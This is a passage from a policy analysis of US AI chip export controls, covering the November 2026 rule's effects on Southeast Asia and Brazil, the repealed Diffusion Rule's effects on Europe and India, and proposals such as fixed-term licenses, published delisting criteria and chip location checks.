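Kevin Chen, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, is more critical. In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, Chen (2026) treats the rule as a greater threat to relations between the two countries than tariffs. He argues that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone to protect its security interests in advanced chips, even at the expense of allies and partners. The timing supports him, because BIS released the rule before the talks on trusted access produced an agreement to keep talking. An American official could answer that Megaspeed is a Singapore company and that the Commerce Department had been investigating it since 2024.

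Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, asked people to look at the whole relationship. Ng (2026) reports in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* that she was encouraged that leading AI companies were still expanding in Singapore. OpenAI had opened a laboratory there in May and Anthropic an office in October. But their expansion does little to help a Singapore cloud company, which has to wait for a license its American competitors don't need.

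### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thailand's government took the rule calmly. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that officials were "prepared" and would examine companies more closely, especially data centers, because Thailand did not want to become a transshipment hub for China (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). In May 2026, American authorities alleged that a Bangkok company had helped divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers to Chinese companies, including Alibaba, according to Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*. The company had ties to Thailand's national AI program, so closer scrutiny may be uncomfortable for Thai officials. Another Thai company, Megaspeed (Thailand), was among the seven that BIS added to the Entity List in November.

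Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect their operations and investment. Earlier in 2026, as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI, Indonesian officials had raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. Ang reports that Megaspeed allegedly sent more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through its regional subsidiaries. The officials found unused server racks without their processors, which suggests that nobody ever installed the chips there. The discovery helps explain why Indonesia is on the list, but the raid also shows that Indonesian officials were willing to help before BIS imposed a license requirement.

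Brazil had less warning of American concerns than the other countries did. On November 17, two days before the rule took effect, *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (Vargas, 2026) still described its starting date as unconfirmed. President Lula's government was assessing the impact that day, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The rule could disrupt the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer and private investment in data centers under Redata, a government incentive program, according to *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026). Queiroz stressed that the rule is not a general embargo, but that Washington will now approve or refuse sales by its own security criteria.

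Souza's *Data center no Brasil* gives another Brazilian explanation, arguing that the rule targets the computing power Brazil hopes to sell abroad. It points to a data center in the state of Ceará for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. But the rule limits serving Chinese companies in every country, so ByteDance would face that limit in Ceará even if Brazil were not on the list, unless it used the chips only to recommend videos. Brazil's place on the list matters more for buyers without a Chinese parent, such as the federal government, which could previously have bought its supercomputer without a license.

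### Who may gain

Johari said the rule would help Malaysia by giving investors and their partners "clear direction". Companies with proper records of their owners and customers could benefit if banks now prefer them to less careful rivals. People in the industry also told Mustaffa that data centers with established customers and a wider range of services might avoid the worst effects. A Johor operator that hosts an online shop's website on ordinary processors faces little risk from BIS.

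The largest gains will probably go to American companies. Google already has a $15 billion project in Malaysia, and it can keep filling its data centers there with chips while local competitors apply for licenses. Malaysia would still get the construction work and electricity sales, but foreign companies would own more of the computing power there.

The direction is also less clear than Johari suggested, since he was seeking clarification of the rule in the same week. Serene Nah, who heads the Asia-Pacific business of the American data center company Digital Realty, pointed out that it was "still an interim rule". BIS could change it after the comment period ends in January, and Wen reports that members of Congress were trying to add further export controls to the annual defense bill. A bank that paused in November until the rules were certain may therefore be delayed further.

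A more lasting effect may be better local oversight. On November 12, four days before BIS released the rule, Johari said Malaysia was considering a law that would let the government monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The scandal and the expectation of American controls probably both contributed to the proposal, as they did to the pause in financing. If the law made operators report who uses their chips, Malaysia could for the first time give Washington useful assurances about Chinese customers. BIS has not said what a country must do to leave the list, so Malaysian lawmakers would have to write the law without knowing whether it would be enough.

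## What happened in Europe and India

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put Poland, Switzerland and India in the same tier as Malaysia, with the same quota of about 50,000 H100s. The November 2026 rule left them off its list of five countries, so their companies can generally buy American AI chips without a license. Any lasting harm to these partners from the AI Diffusion Rule would have come in the four months before the Commerce Department dropped it, or from plans that governments made because they feared a similar rule.

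### A line through the single market

The Diffusion Rule split the European Union's single market, where companies are supposed to compete on equal terms, by putting 10 member states in Tier 1 and 17 in Tier 2. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17 as Austria, Luxembourg, Malta, Cyprus, Greece, Portugal and 11 countries in central and eastern Europe.

The rule also considered where a buyer's ultimate parent was based, so companies from either tier faced restrictions when building in the other. An Estonian company would have needed a license for a large data center in Helsinki, and a Finnish company would have needed a license or validated status for the same data center in Tallinn. EU law treats the two companies alike, but the EU could not require BIS to do so.

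Virkkunen and Šefčovič, two members of the European Commission, the EU's executive, objected in their *Joint Statement* on the day BIS issued the rule. They wanted the EU to be able to buy American chips "without limitations" and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They were looking forward to talks with the next administration, which took office a week later. The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". All three countries were in Tier 2. Members of the European Parliament took the same complaint to the Commission in February.

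The EU shares its public supercomputers among participating countries, so a Polish developer can use a machine in Germany. *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (Science|Business, 2025) reported fears that the rule could derail plans to train AI models on these machines. The rule did require Tier 1 operators to get BIS's permission before renting chips to companies from outside Tier 1 for frontier training. But few users of a public supercomputer could have come near the limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A machine with 25,000 H100s, about the size of Europe's largest, would take almost four months to reach it at 40 percent of its peak, with one developer using the whole machine throughout.

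### Poland and Switzerland

The Polish government worried mainly about the long term. Dariusz Standerski, the deputy minister of digital affairs, thought the limits might not "halt AI advancements in Poland" in the short term, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). Notes from Poland (2025) quoted a deputy minister who called the measures "a long-term problem". The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) similarly expected no noticeable effect at first but a possible risk to Poland's digital strategy for 2035, in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025). That view was reasonable because the rule's quotas ran only through 2027.

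Polish diplomats raised the matter with the American ambassador on January 15 and got a promise of further consultations, according to the Polish Foreign Ministry's *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski's meeting* (2025). Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025) reported that talks with the Trump administration would continue until mid-May. The Commerce Department dropped the rule at that time, citing damage to relations with dozens of countries as one reason. Complaints like Poland's may have helped, but the administration also disliked the rule's complexity and wanted to sell more chips, so it might well have dropped the rule anyway.

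Switzerland is outside the EU, so it couldn't appeal to the single market. The Swiss-American Chamber of Commerce (Swiss AmCham) complained in its newsletter that nobody had explained why Switzerland was in Tier 2, and warned that the country's two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, rely on the chips. Under the small-order exception, each university could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Replacing a large supercomputer in a single order would have been harder, and Swissinfo pointed out that no country besides the US came close to making chips as good.

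Switzerland also hired Akin Gump, one of Washington's largest lobbying firms, to help it get access to chips. According to newspapers cited by Swissinfo, the contract also covers any lobbying against President Trump's 31 percent tariff on Swiss goods, so the fee is not entirely a cost of the chip rule.

### India's public program and its private plans

India's cabinet had approved the IndiaAI Mission, a national computing program that gives startups and researchers cheap access to GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100, in March 2024. An industry representative quoted by Digital Terminal said the plan included more than 10,000 GPUs and 100 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years. *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000 advanced GPUs?* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, gave a range of 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs. Even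 18,000 H100s would have used 36 percent of India's quota, so the rule was no obstacle to the mission as planned.

Private plans were much larger. The Indian conglomerate Reliance and Nvidia wanted to build a 1-gigawatt data center in Jamnagar, Gujarat, and Outlook Business thought the rule might hurt it, along with a project by Nvidia and the Tata Group. Humain's latest plan in Saudi Arabia puts about 27,000 chips in 84 megawatts. At that ratio, a gigawatt would support

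27,000 ÷ 84 × 1,000 ≈ 320,000

recent Nvidia chips. The Diffusion Rule would have let a national validated company have the equivalent of 140,700 B200s in 2027, less than half as many. Reliance would have had to build more slowly or share the site with other validated companies.

American companies' projects in India were also at risk. American and Indian officials, executives and researchers met in India on April 10, 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment reported a predominant Indian view that the rule would constrain American companies building AI infrastructure there. This is consistent with the rule, which let an American cloud company put no more than 7 percent of its computing power in India.

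Takshashila was less worried in January. It noted that the 2027 limit for a validated company, 320,000 H100s, was three times the size of xAI's Colossus, which it described as the world's largest public AI cluster. But by Epoch AI's estimate, Colossus 2 had the computing power of nearly 1.2 million H100s in November 2026, so the same limit would now equal a little over a quarter of the largest cluster's computing power.

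### How much harm could four months do?

The episode probably did Europe and India little harm, because BIS never enforced the rule. Polish officials and Indian industry had expected little effect in the short term, and the rule was repealed before any longer-term effects could appear. By July 2025, Indian companies were free to buy all the chips they needed, according to Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025).

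This argument is convincing about chip deliveries but less so about investment. Takshashila argued in the same piece that the rule would have drawn talent and investment from India to Tier 1 countries. Similarly, a company choosing between Warsaw and Frankfurt in March 2025 already had a reason to choose Frankfurt, even though no quota applied yet. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing new data center commitments in the two groups of EU members before, during and after those four months. But with only a few large projects to compare, they could easily miss a real effect or mistake one delayed project for a trend.

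The diplomatic damage is easier to see. Poland and Switzerland spent months asking for treatment their neighbors got automatically. *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance*, a March 2025 essay in Small Wars Journal, treated the way Washington communicated the restrictions as a problem for the alliance with Poland, separate from any shortage of chips.

### Europe's AI gigafactories

The EU's largest computing project since then is its plan for up to seven AI "gigafactories", data centers big enough to train frontier models. The Commission revealed the plan in February 2025, a month after the Diffusion Rule, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The tender opened on July 30, 2026. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) put the total at about €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors.

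Stan also reported that each site would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, but Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives a second-phase minimum of 75,000 for four medium sites and 100,000 for three large ones. The Commission's description, which the European documentation center CDE Almería reproduces, defines each phase as a multiple of Europe's most powerful existing AI data center. The second-phase minimums are three and four times the size of that data center, so it must have about 25,000 chips.

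| | Each medium site (up to four) | Each large site (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, phase one | At least 25,000 | Up to 50,000 |
| Chips, phase two | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| EU money, phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money, phase two | Up to €400 million more | Up to €800 million more |

The first phase therefore costs the EU at most

4 × 100 + 3 × 200 = €1,000 million,

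and the second €4 billion. Only the first billion is firm. The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which begins in 2028, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. Nor will the EU pay for construction. It promises to buy computing time once a site is running, up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match that. The companies have to finance the building first and find other customers for most of the capacity.

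An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals, but the Commission had received no formal bids by October 22, 2026. That day, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA tras no recibir ofertas* (2026) reported that the Commission was moving the deadline from November 12 to December 3. Bidders on large tenders often wait until the last days, so the lack of bids isn't necessarily a bad sign. EuroHPC JU (2026), the joint body of the EU and participating countries that is the project's buyer, then extended the deadline for the medium sites again, to February 4, 2027, so that governments could finish approving their budgets. Selected sites have up to 18 months from signing to start operating, so some may not open until the second half of 2028.

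Several likely bidders come from former Tier 2 countries. Lithuania and Poland are making a joint proposal, according to ELTA's *Lietuva ir Lenkija kartu kuria Europos dirbtinio intelekto gigagamyklą*. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a five-company group that includes Finland's Nokia and Estonia's Skeleton. Under the Diffusion Rule, 75,000 B200s in Poland would have been 3.4 times the country's quota for 2025 through 2027, so the operator would have needed validated status.

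### Did American policy cause these plans?

The official documents offer little evidence that the gigafactories are a response to American export controls. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists strategic autonomy and "technological independence" among the aims and does not mention the controls. The timing of the February 2025 announcement is consistent with a reaction to the Diffusion Rule, but the EU would have wanted to catch up with American and Chinese developers even without the rule.

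Other parts of the effort are older. EuroHPC JU has deployed 12 public supercomputers, and it oversees 19 smaller "AI factories" that give startups and researchers computing time and support. According to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), the AI factories are based on an earlier regulation, which the gigafactory plan only extends. The EU chose the first seven AI factories in December 2024, a month before BIS issued the Diffusion Rule.

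Eighteen member states have signed the gigafactory program's joint purchasing agreement, eight of the ten former Tier 1 members and only ten of the 17 former Tier 2 members. If exclusion had made governments keener on their own computing power, former Tier 2 members might have been quicker to join. The count gives no sign of such a reaction, though size and wealth probably explain most of the difference, since Malta has less use for a gigafactory than Germany.

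Proposed EU legislation also responds to a problem that Europe would have even without US export controls. On June 3, 2026, the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act, which SEMI Europe (2026), the chip industry's association, describes as closely connected. Open Future cites the Commission's impact assessment for the cloud law, which found that operators often lease new data center space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because contracts with them pay back the investment faster.

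The Commission's clearest response to uncertain access was to secure more American chips. After the 2025 EU-US trade deal, it signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give gigafactory operators "seamless access" to hardware.

### European buildings, American chips

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had already said in July 2025 that American chips "power our AI gigafactories" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The EU pledged to buy $40 billion of them. At about $40,000 each, that is a million chips, well above the 600,000 that all seven gigafactories would need to meet their second-phase minimums.

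In return, the EU agreed to match American security requirements, according to Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025). CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, warned that this could bring back tiers in practice, with access depending on whether Washington trusts a particular data center. For a German company, that would be stricter than the Diffusion Rule, which mainly required it to get certified. A Polish company might prefer such a system to the Diffusion Rule, because it could earn approval for a site by improving security but could not change Poland's tier.

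Gigafactories can still make Europe less vulnerable to a sudden loss of access to AI models. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, users everywhere lost them the same day. A data center in Vilnius running a downloaded open model would have kept working. Its owner would still need American chips a few years later, but would have time to negotiate or look for another supplier. The share of a gigafactory protected in this way depends on its customers. The tender lets large American cloud companies be major early customers, and the services they sell from the site "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Without these companies, the operators might not find enough demand to pay for the building.

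### India's purchases and its own chip

After the repeal, Takshashila suggested that the Indian government reconsider buying computing power itself, since companies could now get their own. The government kept expanding the mission, and by late 2025 it counted about 38,000 GPUs, more than twice the upper end of the earlier plan. This growth continued after BIS dropped the quotas, so the wish to give startups cheap computing power, which was there from the start, explains it better than fear of a quota does. The purchases also left India relying on more foreign chips than before.

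An Indian chip would be a more direct answer. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister of electronics and information technology, has spoken of developing Indian GPUs by 2029. Takshashila wrote that this "could be seen as a response" to American attempts to control the technology, though the minister did not give that reason. The European Commission also hopes that the gigafactories will eventually lead to European-designed processors.

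Designing chips in Bengaluru or Barcelona would reduce dependence on Nvidia, but the foreign direct product rule would probably still cover advanced chips wherever they were designed. If the Secretary of Commerce added India to the November rule's list of countries, an Indian designer could need American permission to import its own chips and might struggle to find a foundry willing to make them.

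## Can access be made dependable without losing control?

Partner countries want to know that the chips they can buy today will still be available when they need more, while American officials want to be able to stop sales if the chips start reaching China. No promise can fully satisfy both, but some would give buyers much more certainty than others for the same loss of American control.

### The bills in Congress

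On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill, which included three chip measures. The House could vote that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed.

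| Bill | What it would do | Position on December 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to review licenses for other advanced chips | In the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Make exporters track their chips abroad | In the defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment | In the defense bill, in a softer form |
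| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export control law to the remote use of chips | Separate bill, but the defense bill has its own requirement on remote access |
| GAIN AI Act | Put American buyers ahead of buyers in countries of concern | Dropped from the previous year's defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it |
| Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act | Set up a program to promote AI exports to allies and partners | Separate bill |

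Most of these bills would make restrictions more durable without making access more dependable. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defense bill would require Commerce to license remote access to AI chips. BIS could then no longer abandon that policy with a press release. A data center owner in Johor would know that serving large Chinese customers will remain difficult, but not whether it can buy chips to serve anyone else.

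Congress can also break commitments. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced in both chambers, would cancel every existing license to supply advanced chips to companies from countries of concern. The annual defense bill also gives Congress a chance to change policy every year.

The 30-day review in the House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would give Congress limited power to block a license. Congress would have to enact a joint resolution, which the president could veto, so opponents would usually need two-thirds of both chambers. The Washington Examiner's *Say no to veto*, an opinion piece, expresses concern about the signal this power would send to American allies. But the review covers only sales to countries of concern and their companies, so a French or Malaysian buyer without a parent company from one of those countries would not face a vote.

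### A promise to American companies

The Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced, also contains the closest thing in these bills to a guarantee of access. It would let chips go without a license to any country except Macau and those in the arms-embargoed group, as long as a "trusted United States person" kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, an American company would have to secure its chips, check its customers and pass yearly audits. It could not install most of its computing power abroad, and entities based in countries of concern could own no more than 10 percent of the company.

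The AI Diffusion Rule also made American companies keep half of their computing power in the United States, but it added a limit for each country. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 in Malaysia under that rule and could put 500,000 there under the bill. The bill would also let the company build in Saudi Arabia without the license it needs now.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could still limit access despite the exemption, which lifts the license requirements in only two sections of the regulations, 742.6 and 744.23. The exemption would cover the November requirement for Malaysia and the other four countries, which is in section 742.6. But the control on data centers with large Chinese customers is in section 744.24, where BIS could add more restrictions. BIS could also set standards that few companies meet.

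A supporter quoted in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* praised the bill for "faster exports to trusted allies", but the text offers allies less than that. Its exemption requires the chips to stay under American control, and BIS need only "consider options" for extending it to allied countries. A bank in Kuala Lumpur could rent from Amazon with more confidence, but a Malaysian cloud company would gain nothing and would face a better-supplied competitor.

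The Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act would do more for foreign buyers in principle. Legisletter's *H.R. 6996*, a summary of the bill, describes a program much like the one Trump created by executive order. If Congress wrote the program into law, a later president couldn't end it just by signing another order. But promoting a sale doesn't guarantee a license for it.

### Agreements between governments

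An agreement with Malaysia could cover Malaysian companies as well as American ones. The United States might promise to license a stated number of chips over five years and to give a year's notice of any general restriction. In return, Malaysia could share its customs records, admit inspectors and require data centers to disclose their customers.

The American promise would be hard to enforce. A president can usually withdraw from an executive agreement, the kind that does not go to the Senate. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and it would almost certainly contain an exception for national security, which is the reason BIS gives for restricting chips. Neither kind of agreement would prevent a reversal, though either would make one more embarrassing, and Malaysia could stop its inspections in response.

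Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on supply chains for AI, suggests that a looser commitment gives partners little protection. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025, according to *Pax Silica* (2026), an article on the Irish left-wing site Socialist Voice. Singapore was still put on BIS's list in November 2026. The other five foreign signers were not, but four of them had been in Tier 1 under the Diffusion Rule and would probably have been left off anyway.

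On November 16, the day BIS released its rule, Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reported a new declaration by the United States and nine partners. They agreed to set up five working groups on protecting strategic technologies and critical infrastructure, and imposed no immediate trade restrictions. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) questions how governments will pay for and monitor the accompanying plans, which include a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. Neither the working groups nor the fund obliges BIS to license chip exports.

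Signing may have helped Singapore get a hearing sooner, since it was discussing "trusted access" with the United States within two days of the rule's release. But the two countries' military ties could explain that just as well.

### A common regime for chip-making allies

Advanced chips also depend on factories and equipment in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. These countries and the United States could keep a common list of approved partners and agree that no member may unilaterally cut off a country on the list. Thailand's access would then no longer depend on one US cabinet secretary.

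For this to work, the United States would have to stop using its foreign direct product rule against approved countries without its allies' consent. Getting that consent would make it much slower to act. If the South Korean government doubted the evidence against a Thai dealer, smuggling could continue for months while the allies argued. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, makes decisions by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block them. A small group of allies would agree more often, but its members would still have different commercial interests.

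American policy is moving in the other direction. Faisal reports that the MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. Negotiators softened the servicing terms, so the Dutch company ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not be banned from doing so. Allies have little reason to expect a vote on chip export policy if they are given five months to follow American policy on equipment.

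### The case for keeping discretion

The officials who would have to give up power have good reasons to refuse, one of which is that technical limits go out of date. The Senate bill freezes its definitions of advanced chips until 24 months after the Commerce Secretary submits a strategy for winning the AI race, and it sets no deadline for the strategy. If the Secretary took a year to write it, the same definitions would apply for three years.

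The sponsors did prepare for faster chips. The bill bans exports to China of older models with a TPP of 21,000 or more, but for models released after January 1, 2026, the threshold is only 4,800. BIS could still use its general powers to restrict weaker chips. A fixed TPP limit would be more dangerous in a law that guaranteed Malaysia every chip up to that limit, because BIS could not respond if designers found a way to get far more out of those chips.

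Information about buyers changes too. In November 2023, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia partner. If the United States had then guaranteed chips to Singapore's cloud companies for five years, Megaspeed could have claimed them until 2028. American officials began investigating it in 2024, but they might not have been able to prove a breach to an arbitrator, especially if their evidence came from intelligence sources.

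When the United States promises a country chips, it also gives up a way to put pressure on that country. The law firm Jenner & Block wrote in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* in May 2025 that the administration might use new chip restrictions as leverage in trade talks and other negotiations. Malaysia, for example, would have had less reason to add an American system to its national AI project if a treaty had already guaranteed its supply of Nvidia chips.

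Wrongly allowing a shipment is also harder to reverse than wrongly refusing one. A buyer who is wrongly refused loses time and money, but BIS can approve the shipment later. If BIS is bound to allow a shipment it should have stopped, a Chinese military laboratory may train a model on the chips, and nobody can take back what the laboratory learned.

I think these arguments justify a power to stop deliveries when there is evidence against a buyer or when the technology changes, but they are a poor reason to make a hospital in Penang wait because of a list that BIS has not explained. The leverage argument is the hardest to answer, since pressure works partly because the other side doesn't know what Washington will do. But that leverage will shrink if Huawei can supply small countries by about 2030, so the United States can probably get more for a promise now than it could then.

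Fixed-term licenses, published criteria and location checks hold up best against both sets of objections. With all three in place, BIS could still act against a particular buyer but would have less reason to cut off a whole country.

### Licenses that cover the first set of chips

BIS could license all the chips for a new data center before construction starts, for a term of perhaps five years, and promise not to restrict their use afterward unless the owner breaks the conditions. The owner would still be uncertain about the next generation of chips, but by then the first generation would have earned some money.

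In the invented example of a site that costs 100 to build, the site was worth 150 with a steady supply of chips and 40 if the supply stopped. Suppose a guaranteed first set raises the second figure to 90. With a 30 percent chance of a later stop, building now gains

0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 90 − 100 = 32,

about the same as waiting a year. Without the guarantee, building now gained only 17. A bank that had lent 70 would also be safe, because the site would be worth more than the loan even if deliveries stopped.

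The United States would give up the power to halt the first deliveries for reasons unrelated to the buyer, such as a trade dispute. It would keep its influence over the next purchase. The guarantee should protect the chips but not every use of them, so the buyer would still need permission to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

BIS could start writing such licenses at once, but under its current regulations it could also revoke them without notice. To prevent this, Congress would have to limit revocation to stated grounds, such as diversion, false statements or a serious new threat, and let license holders challenge a decision in court. BIS would also need more staff to investigate buyers properly before it commits itself.

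### A way off the list

BIS could publish the conditions for leaving its list, for instance that data centers disclose their large customers, that customs officers answer American requests within 30 days, and that inspectors can account for nearly all the chips in a random sample. It could then review each country every six months and publish its reasons.

The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, does something similar. It publishes a list of countries with weak controls, agrees on an action plan with each, and removes a country once it has carried out the plan.

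BIS would need an exception for emergencies. It could add a country to the list immediately on secret evidence, but the listing would expire after, say, 180 days unless BIS renewed it with at least a general explanation. BIS would lose little control, because an official with real evidence could renew the listing. A government could also pass the required law and not enforce it, so the criteria should cover results, such as missing chips, as well as legislation.

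BIS could abandon its own criteria as easily as it wrote them, and courts could do little about it. Congress could make them harder to drop by requiring BIS to have criteria, reviews and expiry dates. If Congress left the details to BIS, the law would not go out of date when Nvidia releases a new chip.

### Checking the chip instead of the country

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that BIS would have less reason to restrict chip sales to Malaysia if it could tell that the chips were still there. They claim that tracking would let companies sell to Malaysia or Indonesia without fear that the chips would move on to China, according to the news article *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that backs the bill, says that with location checks, BIS would not have to choose between broad restrictions and large-scale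 smuggling.

One option is the signal-timing check that BIS suggested in the AI Diffusion Rule, in which a chip answers a message from a trusted server. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within *t* milliseconds means that the chip is at most

200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t*

kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. The method can't reliably tell Johor from Singapore, just across the water, but it doesn't need to if the aim is to keep chips out of China. It does need a secure way to identify each chip, or a smuggler could leave another computer in Malaysia to answer for it.

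The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 does not require this method. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require some mechanism for detecting diversion, and periodic audits would be enough. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described nonexpert, objects that a company could move incriminating equipment before periodic inspections, and wants random ones. That change is sensible and would cost buyers little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the government's own spending at only about $12 million through 2031.

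In late November, Nvidia announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which specialize in renting out AI chips, to install software that can track processors for government audits. Nvidia could drop this policy at any time, so a legal requirement would be more dependable.

Some governments may dislike having their chips send location data to an American company, especially governments like Malaysia's that have considered Huawei because they want more control over their data. A location check also can't show who is using a chip. Tracking might have revealed Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips within days, but it would not have identified Alibaba as a customer renting the others. Since Chinese companies probably get more computing power by renting than by smuggling, location checks can replace country limits only if BIS also keeps its limit on serving Chinese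 customers.

BIS could most easily start with small buyers. An unlinked data center with fewer than 759 H100s can't exceed that limit, so the main remaining risk is that someone ships its chips to China. BIS could drop the license requirement for unlinked sites of this size in the five countries if their chips pass regular location checks. A university in Kuala Lumpur could then buy a server without waiting for a license, and BIS would know more about the server's location than it does now.
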